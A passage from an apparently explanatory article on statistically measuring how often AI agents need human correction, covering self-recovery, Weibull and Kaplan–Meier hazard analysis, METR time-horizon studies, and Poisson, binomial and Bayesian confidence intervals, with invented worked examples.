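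Two language models independently marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every annotation. They counted an error as recovered only if the record contained evidence that the agent had removed the problem. By this standard, the agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors themselves, or 52%. The share was 54.8% on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, while the slowest took 78 and 48 steps.

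An impatient supervisor can therefore greatly shorten the measured mean. Suppose Agent A fixes 52% of its errors, as the ReInBench agents did, and its 60 required corrections were for the remaining 48%. It would have made about 124 errors in total. A supervisor who corrected every error and recorded each correction as required would report a mean of 2.0 hours instead of 4.2 for the same work.

This problem may grow as agents improve. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. If this trend continues, supervisors who keep stepping in at the same point will make more unnecessary corrections, and the measured mean will understate the improvement.

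ReInBench can't show exactly how many interventions are unnecessary, because Duan and colleagues made no interventions. Recovering from an error is also different from completing the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all the annotated errors in a run, and still completed 20.6% when they recovered from none, so some of the unrecovered errors evidently did not need correcting either.

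Censoring also affects the recovery times, because the medians cover only errors from which the agent recovered before the recording ended. On the desktop tasks, the faster half of these recoveries account for little more than a quarter of all errors, so a supervisor who waited two steps would find most errors still unresolved. Some of the errors left unresolved at the end of the recording might have been resolved if the run had continued.

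It is hard to tell the two kinds of error apart when they occur. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the task and up to five recent steps to estimate whether an agent will recover. It classified 74 to 77% of errors correctly, depending on the model, but missed 25 to 41% of the errors that the agent never resolved. The study did not test people, so a human supervisor might do better or worse.

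A team can at least make its figures consistent by setting a fixed number of steps for supervisors to wait before correcting an error that the agent could still undo. Waiting makes no sense if the next action would delete a customer's data. To check whether a correction was required, the team could copy the agent's files and conversation at the moment of the intervention and let the copy continue without help in an isolated environment.

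### Agents that retry and recover silently

Some engineers think the measure doesn't suit agents at all. The 2026 tianpan.co blog post *MTBF Is Dead When Your Agent Self-Heals* argues that MTBF needs separate, visible failures with gaps between them, whereas an agent may fail, retry and switch tools several times within one successful request. In its example, an unnamed team's agent had a 98% success rate but used four times the expected number of tokens. The median successful request took 2.7 tool calls instead of the one intended. The post also argues that failures are not independent, since an agent with a wrong belief about a tool will make the same mistake on every retry.

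Much of this objection no longer applies once the analyst defines the event and the clock, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Even for ordinary machines, NIST leaves the definition of a failure to the engineer and the customer. If the event is a required correction, a successful retry does not count, and the time between events is as easy to measure as it is for a machine. Repeated mistakes with the same cause make the estimate less certain, but dividing hours by corrections still gives the average time between corrections in the log.

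The objection is right about what the mean leaves out, and retries can even make the mean look better. Suppose Agent A began to retry so often that the same 1,000 tasks took 500 hours, still with 60 required corrections. Its mean time between corrections would double to 8.3 hours, although it needed just as much help and took twice as long. The blog post recommends tracking the extra tool calls, retries and tokens behind each success, and the number of recovery attempts in each run. It claims, plausibly but without data, that recovery attempts increase before the success rate falls. Even without those records, reporting time per task next to the mean would reveal the problem, because Agent A's time per task would have risen from 15 minutes to 30.

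## Does the risk of a correction rise or fall during a task?

Agent A's 15% chance of getting through eight hours without a correction is based on a constant hazard. The hazard could fall during a task if most mistakes come from misreading the request at the start, or rise if small errors build up in the files the agent has edited.

Engineers often describe these possibilities with the *Weibull distribution*. It gives the chance of getting through $t$ hours without a correction, and the hazard after $t$ hours, as

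$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k} \qquad\qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale $s$ stretches or shrinks the time axis, and the shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes during the run. The hazard falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. If $k = 1$, the hazard is constant and the first formula becomes the exponential one used for Agent A. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by $2^{k-1}$, which is 0.76 for $k = 0.6$ and 2 for $k = 2$.

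The three invented agents below all have a mean of 4.2 hours to the first correction.

| Chance of no correction (invented) | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 79% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 58% | 79% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| 24 hours | 2.6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The agent with $k = 0.6$ needs help in about a fifth of 15-minute runs, while the agent with $k = 2$ almost never does.

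### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The dispute over which shape fits AI agents began with test results from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives agents software tasks and measures or estimates how long each task takes a person. It then fits a curve that predicts each agent's success rate from this human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

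In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This would make sense if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

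A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He also fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents. Overall, these curves matched the data about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

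There were already signs that the constant-hazard model fit poorly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. On a Weibull curve, ratios of 4 and 6 give $k$ of about 0.82 and 0.63. People's results departed further from the model. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the data combined people of different abilities.

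Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found $k$ below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. They changed little as models improved, because newer models mostly had a lower hazard at every length, with the shape much the same.

The fit did not show that the Weibull curve was the right one. Ord noted that METR's own curve fitted slightly better, and that the two curves gave very different estimates for very reliable performance. The task length, measured in human time, at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time was 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's.

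### How constant hazards can produce a falling curve

None of these analyses measured how the hazard changed within a single run. METR recorded only whether each run succeeded, so its curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that combining tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall.

To see why, suppose Agent A starts 1,000 eight-hour runs. Half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.04 corrections per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 0.44. The average rate at the start is 0.24, the same as in Agent A's log. The table shows the number of runs that have not yet needed a correction.

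| Hours elapsed (invented) | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | Hazard per hour in the runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 480 | 322 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 426 | 86 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 363 | 15 | 0.06 |

After eight hours, 378 runs are left, or 38%. If every run had a hazard of 0.24, only 15% would be left. The hazard among the remaining runs has fallen by about three-quarters, although the hazard within each run has stayed the same. The hard runs needed corrections early and dropped out of the count, so the runs that remain are mostly easy. A Weibull curve through the shares left after one and eight hours has $k = 0.71$, even though $k = 1$ in every run.

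Statisticians call unmeasured differences of this kind *frailty*. The term comes from the study of mortality, where the frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier than the original group.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows that a curve across tasks can reveal little about the hazard within them. If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ across tasks could come from any within-task shape of 0.6 or more. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

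The same applies to METR's own curve, which gives the success rate on tasks of human time $t$ as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. Zhao proves that this curve is compatible with any within-task shape $k \geq \beta$. The 80% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times shorter than the 50% horizon, so METR's ratios of 4 to 6 put $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1. Again, a constant or rising hazard would fit. Zhao also simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed greatly in difficulty. A Weibull fit gave $k = 0.53$, below the typical value that Hamilton found for AI models.

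Real tasks do differ this much. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. It succeeded all eight times on 77 tasks and failed all eight times on 28. If every task had been equally hard, about 7 tasks would have succeeded every time and almost certainly none would have failed every time.

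Human time explains only part of the difference. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. If runs were independent and difficulty depended only on the model and the human time, all of a model's runs on a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. They also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models on average.

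### Repeated runs of the same task

Running the same task more than once holds its difficulty fixed, so repeated runs can help separate frailty from a change in the hazard. If a task's hazard is constant, two eight-hour runs carry the same total risk as one 16-hour run. In the invented mixture, 26% of tasks would get through two eight-hour runs without a correction, the same share as would get through one 16-hour run. If every task had the same 38% chance of getting through one eight-hour run, only 14% would get through two.

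If the hazard rises within a task, the 16-hour run is riskier than the two shorter ones, because its second half is more dangerous than its first. If the hazard falls, the long run is safer. For a Weibull hazard, Zhao derives the relation

$$P(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ both succeed}) = P(\text{one run of length } 2^{1/k}\,t \text{ succeeds})$$

Two eight-hour runs are as risky as one run of 11.3 hours if $k = 2$, or one of 32 hours if $k = 0.5$. An analyst can therefore estimate $1/k$ by finding the run length at which the success rate equals the rate at which both eight-hour runs succeed. The hazard is constant if $1/k$ is 1, rises during the run if it is below 1, and falls if it is above 1.

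For tasks at the 50% horizon on METR's curve with $\beta = 0.8$, two runs would both succeed 33% of the time if $k = 0.8$, 36% if $k = 1$ and 43% if $k = 2$. These differences are small, so distinguishing a slightly falling hazard from a constant one would take a great many repeated runs.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data

METR has published individual run outcomes in two releases, one with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and the other with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Zhao estimated $1/k$ separately for each model. The releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

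In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for $1/k$ was entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore give no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, although many intervals are too wide to rule out a fall.

The evidence for a rising hazard comes from models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, which Zhao calls frontier models. The table shows how many of them had an interval entirely below 1.

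| Runs or tasks included | 170-task release | 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5, the estimate from pairs in different batches was 0.30 in the first release (interval 0.12 to 0.54) and 0.45 in the second (interval 0.23 to 0.82). These correspond to $k$ of about 3.3 and 2.2, which means the hazard rises steeply.

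The result for the newer release is fragile because it disappears when the tasks are split by how METR obtained their human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR based 29% of those times on expert estimates. Zhao has not identified the cause of the disagreement but suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the two sets of tasks may explain it.

Even the older release supports a rising hazard only under assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. One assumption is that repeated runs of a task are independent. Runs launched together may share a server fault, for example, and their agreement would look like a rising hazard. Zhao reduced this problem by comparing runs from batches started at least an hour apart, but separate batches could still share a cause. The older release's frontier estimates would rise to 1 if the remaining correlation between runs were 0.57 to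 0.77. That is strong, but Zhao's check for correlation within batches was too imprecise to rule it out for these models.

The analysis also assumes that the spread of difficulty does not change with task length, that METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs were unrelated to the runs' outcomes, and that METR's curve has the right form. Most importantly, interpreting $k$ as a hazard within a task assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours, but METR never observed one task at several lengths. If four-hour tasks are a harder kind of task, $k$ above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time.

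Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. An argument with this many steps would benefit from outside review. METR's tests also don't measure intervention rates. They record whether an agent failed by the end of a task, with nobody correcting it, and the time axis is human working time rather than the agent's own.

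### Why the cause of a decline matters

A supervisor who cannot tell easy runs from hard ones can still use a falling hazard curve to decide how often to check. In the invented mixture, a run that has gone eight hours without a correction has a hazard of only 0.06 per hour, because it is probably an easy one. Checking such runs less often would be reasonable whether the decline came from frailty or from a falling risk within each run.

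The cause matters when the manager changes the work. Suppose a team splits an eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks, each starting afresh. If the hazard is constant within tasks, the total risk stays the same. If the hazard truly falls with $k = 0.6$, splitting multiplies the accumulated hazard by 2.3, because the agent goes through the risky opening eight times. If the hazard rises with $k = 2$, splitting cuts the accumulated hazard to an eighth. Zhao's results and Hamilton's would therefore lead to opposite advice if applied directly to corrections.

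### When errors start and when people see them

The shape of the risk curve also depends on which event the analyst times. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided the outcome, and by about step 12, half were beyond recovery. Only around step 16 had half produced a visible sign of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run.

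These figures cover only runs that failed, so they can't show on their own that the hazard is high early in a run. Calculating a hazard requires knowing how many runs were still free of error at each step, including those that later succeeded. A failing agent may also continue for a long time after its mistake, which makes the mistake look early as a share of the run. Wang et al. describe a run in which an agent messaged the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

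The delay shows how a log of corrections could mislead. If users step in only when they see a symptom, there will be few corrections early in the task and more later. The hazard of a correction would then rise even if most errors came at the start. A manager needs the time of the correction to plan a staff rota, but needs the time of the error to decide when to check the agent's work.

### Reporting corrections by elapsed time and task length

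A team can check whether the hazard changes during a task before it quotes a single mean. The simplest way is to divide elapsed time into bands and calculate a *piecewise rate* for each, which is the number of corrections in the band divided by the agent-hours in it. The team should also calculate these rates separately for short and long tasks, using lengths estimated before the work began.

Suppose Agent A's 800 short tasks took 7.5 minutes each and its 200 long tasks took 45 minutes each, for a total of 250 hours. Suppose also that 36 of its 60 corrections came in short tasks and 24 in long ones.

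| Corrections per agent-hour (invented) | First 7.5 minutes | After 7.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 36 in 100 hours = 0.36 | none ran this long |
| Long tasks | 4 in 25 hours = 0.16 | 20 in 125 hours = 0.16 |
| All tasks | 40 in 125 hours = 0.32 | 20 in 125 hours = 0.16 |

In the combined log, the rate halves after 7.5 minutes, but among the long tasks it doesn't change. The combined rate falls because the short tasks, which need more help per hour, have ended by then. For this agent, separate means of 2.8 hours between corrections on short tasks and 6.3 hours on long ones are more useful than the overall mean of 4.2 hours. Tasks within each group may still differ in their underlying risk of correction (frailty), which could also make the group's rate decline.

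A *Kaplan–Meier curve* shows the same information as the share of runs that have not yet needed a correction:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of runs still going without a correction just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that need their first correction then. Suppose 100 runs start, 10 need a correction in the first hour, and 40 others finish at the end of that hour. If 5 of the remaining 50 need a correction in the second hour, the estimated chance of running two hours without a correction is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. Dividing all 15 corrections by the original 100 runs and subtracting the result from 1 would give 85%, because this counts the 40 finished runs as if they had also run through the second hour without a correction.

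This curve assumes no particular shape for the hazard, but like the mean, it can be misleading if the runs that finish early differ in risk from the rest. Tasks of different lengths may differ in risk, which is another reason to draw a separate curve for each length.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs of an artificial test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward immediately in about 6% of runs and at some point in about 18%, so the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step after the first step.

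Part of that drop could be frailty, because the runs came from eight families of models and some were much more likely than others to take the reward early. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression with a separate baseline for every step and additional terms for the model and the test conditions:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\beta$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is run $i$'s chance of ending at step $t$ if it has lasted that long, $\alpha_t$ is the baseline for that step, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ records the model and conditions. A team could use the same regression for corrections, treating bands of agent time as the steps and including the task's type and estimated length in $\mathbf{x}_i$. If the estimated $\alpha_t$ stay roughly constant, one mean for each kind of task is a fair description. If they change markedly, the team should report the curve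 or the rate in each band.

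## How much observation a rate needs

Splitting a log by task type and elapsed time leaves fewer corrections for estimating each rate. In the invented log for Agent A, the rate for the first 7.5 minutes of long tasks came from only 4 of the 60 corrections. The precision of a rate depends on the number of corrections used to estimate it, so watching for longer helps only because it adds corrections.

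Under the Poisson model, a count with mean $\lambda t$ also has variance $\lambda t$. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda t}$, or $1/\sqrt{\lambda t}$ as a share of the mean. In a bell-shaped normal distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For a rate based on $k$ corrections, this gives

$$\text{relative margin of error} \approx \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}}$$

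Sixty corrections give a margin of about ±25%, and four give ±98%. Turning the formula round gives the exposure a team needs for a chosen relative margin $r$:

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1.96}{r}\right)^2$$

| Margin of error | Corrections needed | Tasks at a 6% rate | Tasks at a 0.6% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 250 | 2,500 |
| ±20% | 96 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 6,400 | 64,000 |

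Halving the margin of error takes four times as many corrections. Measurement also takes more tasks as agents improve, because an agent that needs a tenth as many corrections per task must be observed over ten times as many tasks for the same relative precision. A manager may not need that precision, though. A rate of 0.6% with a margin of ±50% is still below 1%.

A broader counting rule narrows the margin by including more events, but it changes what the rate measures. In 1,000 turns like those that Baumann and colleagues examined, there would be about 45 interruptions, for a margin of ±29%. Adding the pushback after finished turns would bring the count to 502 and the margin to about ±9%, but the rate would no longer measure how often users interrupt the agent.

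These margins assume that corrections are independent, and they are too narrow when corrections come in clusters. They also assume that the team decided in advance how long to watch and did not stop because the rate looked good.

### An exact interval for a count

The normal approximation is symmetrical, while small Poisson counts are not, because a count can't fall below zero. An alternative that Garwood published in 1936 uses the Poisson distribution itself. Its upper limit is the expected count at which a result as low as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is the expected count at which a result as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. For $k$ corrections, the limits are

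$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(k+1)}$$

where $\chi^2_{q,\,d}$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. Spreadsheets and statistical software have a function for it. When $k = 0$, the lower limit is zero.

The chi-squared distribution arises from the waiting times between corrections. An agent has $k$ or fewer corrections by time $t$ if and only if correction number $k+1$ comes after $t$. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the wait for that correction is the sum of $k+1$ independent exponential gaps, and $2\lambda$ times this sum has a chi-squared distribution with $2(k+1)$ degrees of freedom.

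The exact limits for up to six events below come from McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*.

| Corrections | Exact 95% limits for the expected count | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| 60 | 45.8 to 77.2 | 44.8 to 75.2 |

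Dividing the limits by the exposure gives limits for the rate. Agent A's 60 corrections in 250 hours give 0.18 to 0.31 corrections per hour. The mean time between corrections is the inverse of the rate, which gives an estimate of 4.2 hours and an interval of 3.2 to 5.5 hours. A user with 3 corrections in 50 tasks, or 12.5 hours, would have the same estimate, but the interval would run from 1.4 to 20 hours, too wide to tell whether the agent needs help several times a day or every few days.

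The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more. Part of the reason, according to McMaster University, is that the upper limit is never below 3.69, so it can't fall below a true expected count smaller than that. Patil and Kulkarni (2012), in *Comparison of Confidence Intervals for the Poisson Mean*, compared 19 methods and recommended Garwood's interval and three close approximations to it when the analyst knows nothing about the rate. They advised against using the plain normal interval in any application.

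For expected counts below 2, Patil and Kulkarni preferred two modified versions of the normal interval, partly because these are shorter. That advice may not carry over to agent logs, because they rounded every limit outwards to a whole number of events before comparing the methods. This rounding makes a large difference when the interval is only a few events wide.

### Intervals for proportions

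When the figure is the share of tasks with a required correction, the binomial model replaces the Poisson. The usual textbook interval for an observed proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ tasks is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With no corrections, the square root is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if the agent could never need help. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It includes every possible true proportion $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, calculating the standard error from $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z = 1.96$, gives

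$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The *Jeffreys interval* is a Bayesian alternative. It starts from a distribution for $p$ that represents very little knowledge, updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95%. For $k$ corrections in $n$ tasks, its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a beta distribution with parameters $k+\tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$, except that the lower limit is zero when $k = 0$. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* applies Garwood's reasoning to the binomial distribution.

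| Method | 0 of 50 tasks | 3 of 50 tasks | 60 of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0% | −0.6 to 12.6% | 4.5 to 7.5% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 2.1 to 16.2% | 4.7 to 7.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 4.9% | 1.7 to 15.2% | 4.7 to 7.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 7.1% | 1.3 to 16.5% | 4.6 to 7.7% |

With 60 corrections, the choice of method hardly matters. With three or none, it does.

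Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods for evaluations of language models, which increasingly use small sets of expensive questions. They simulated test results from known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. On a real test of tool use with 20 questions, some of the normal intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even in small samples.

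Correction rates are usually near zero, where the normal approximation can fail even with hundreds of tasks. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often its 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which occur about 15% of the time. With 591 trials, the upper limit for these samples is just above 0.5%. With 592, it is just below, so their intervals all miss the true rate.

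Textbooks often advise using the normal interval only if the expected number of events is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found that this doesn't guarantee good coverage. In large samples that meet the threshold of 5, coverage can still be as low as 87.5%.

"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, it recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which is simpler and gives similar results. It calls the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", but that interval is the only one in the table that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. A team that has promised a customer such a guarantee may accept the wider interval.

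When events are very rare, the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often. Its coverage falls to 84% at an expected count of about 0.18, because a single event lifts the lower limit above the true rate. This matters little for decisions about supervision, which depend on the upper limit. The Jeffreys interval has a more serious problem for these decisions, because its upper limit after zero events is too low. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing that limit with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which raises it from 4.9% to 7.1% for 50 tasks without a correction.

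### When there are no corrections

A log without any corrections can still put a ceiling on the rate. If each task needs a correction with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ tasks in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

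This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and limited it to samples of more than 30. With 10 tasks, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, but with 50 tasks they nearly agree, at 6.0% and 5.8%.

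Fifty tasks without a correction are therefore compatible with a rate of almost 6%, which is Agent A's actual rate. A user with this record might wrongly conclude that the agent no longer needs watching.

The rule uses 3.00, while the exact two-sided interval for zero events ends at 3.69 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A team that only wants to know how high the rate could be can put the full 5% on one side, which gives 3.00.

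Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is $3/167$, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk, so the result is no evidence that the new agent is safer.

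*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a situation even closer to an agent supervisor's. A hospital stops using continuous heart monitoring for low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack, and after six months none of the 100 patients has come to harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

The bound also works when there have been a few corrections. For $k$ corrections, the multiplier is the expected count at which seeing $k$ or fewer has a 5% chance, which equals $\tfrac12\chi^2_{0.95,\,2(k+1)}$. Dividing the multiplier by the target rate gives the number of tasks needed. The days in the table assume 1,000 tasks a day, which at Agent A's pace would take 10 or 11 copies running around the clock.

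| Corrections seen | Multiplier | Bound of 1 in 100 | Bound of 1 in 1,000 | Bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 tasks (0.3 days) | 3,000 tasks (3 days) | 30,000 tasks (30 days) |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 tasks (0.5 days) | 4,740 tasks (4.7 days) | 47,400 tasks (47 days) |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 tasks (0.6 days) | 6,300 tasks (6.3 days) | 63,000 tasks (63 days) |

When the target is 1 in 1,000, each correction adds more than 1,500 tasks to the original 3,000. A team should choose its row before it starts, because extending the period after a disappointing result weakens the 95% guarantee. Lower targets quickly become impractical. A bound of 1 in a million would take 3 million tasks with no corrections, or more than eight years at this pace.

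A good agent can easily fail to reach the bound. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a correction. Allowing up to two corrections in 6,300 tasks raises its chance of staying within the limit to 39%. A team that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the target needs to observe it for much longer still.

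### Comparing two rates

Comparing two agents takes more corrections than measuring one, because both counts are uncertain. For counts that are not too small, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two rates is roughly normal, with variance

$$\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}$$

A common planning target is 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is as large as the team supposes. With equal exposure, a true ratio of $R$ between the worse and the better rate, and the usual 5% significance level, the worse agent needs an expected count of

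$$k_{\text{worse}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+R)}{(\ln R)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a halved rate, $R$ is 2, so the study needs about 49 corrections from the worse agent and 25 from the better one. If the worse agent has Agent A's rate of 6%, each agent has to do about 820 tasks. If the worse agent's rate is 0.6%, each has to do about 8,200.

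Smaller improvements take far more observation to detect. For a 20% reduction, from 6% to 4.8%, the counts rise to about 355 and 284 corrections, and each agent needs about 5,900 tasks. A team that releases a new version every few weeks may never collect enough corrections to tell whether a release brought an improvement of this size.

Even a study that goes as planned gives a rough estimate. With 49 and 25 corrections, the estimated ratio of the better rate to the worse is 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.83, so the improvement could be anywhere from 17% to 68%.

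The same method can check whether Agent A needs more help on short tasks. The short tasks had 36 corrections in 100 hours and the long ones had 24 in 150 hours, so the hourly rate was 2.25 times as high on short tasks. The interval for this ratio is 1.3 to 3.8, which excludes equal rates. The first 7.5 minutes of each long task had 4 corrections in 25 hours altogether. Using only that data for the long tasks gives the same ratio but an interval of 0.8 to 6.3, so the two rates could be equal.

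Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the amount of observation needed to compare them. Bowyer and colleagues point out that differences in question difficulty partly cancel out when two models answer the same questions, provided the models tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose one agent needs correction on 49 tasks and the other on 25, including 15 tasks where both do. Those 15 don't help distinguish the agents, which leaves 34 tasks where only the first needed correction and 10 where only the second did. The difference of 24 is 3.6 standard errors in a paired analysis, compared with 2.8 if the analyst ignores the pairing.

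### Adding what the team already knows

A team that tests a new version of an agent usually knows something about its likely rate. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the new data, and updates it to a *posterior*. For Poisson counts, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

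The probability of $k$ corrections in exposure $t$ is proportional to $\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+t$ in place of $b$. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{a+k}{b+t} = \frac{b}{b+t}\cdot\frac{a}{b} + \frac{t}{b+t}\cdot\frac{k}{t}$$

which is a weighted average of the prior mean $a/b$ and the observed rate $k/t$. The prior counts as $a$ corrections in $b$ tasks that the team never observed. Those imaginary tasks dominate the result until the real ones outnumber them.

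The next table applies four priors to two invented logs. It gives the value that the rate stays below with 95% posterior probability.

| Prior | 0 corrections in 50 tasks | 60 corrections in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys: $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Flat: $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Like the old version: $a = 6$, $b = 100$ | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Optimistic: $a = 1$, $b = 100$ | 2.0% | 6.8% |

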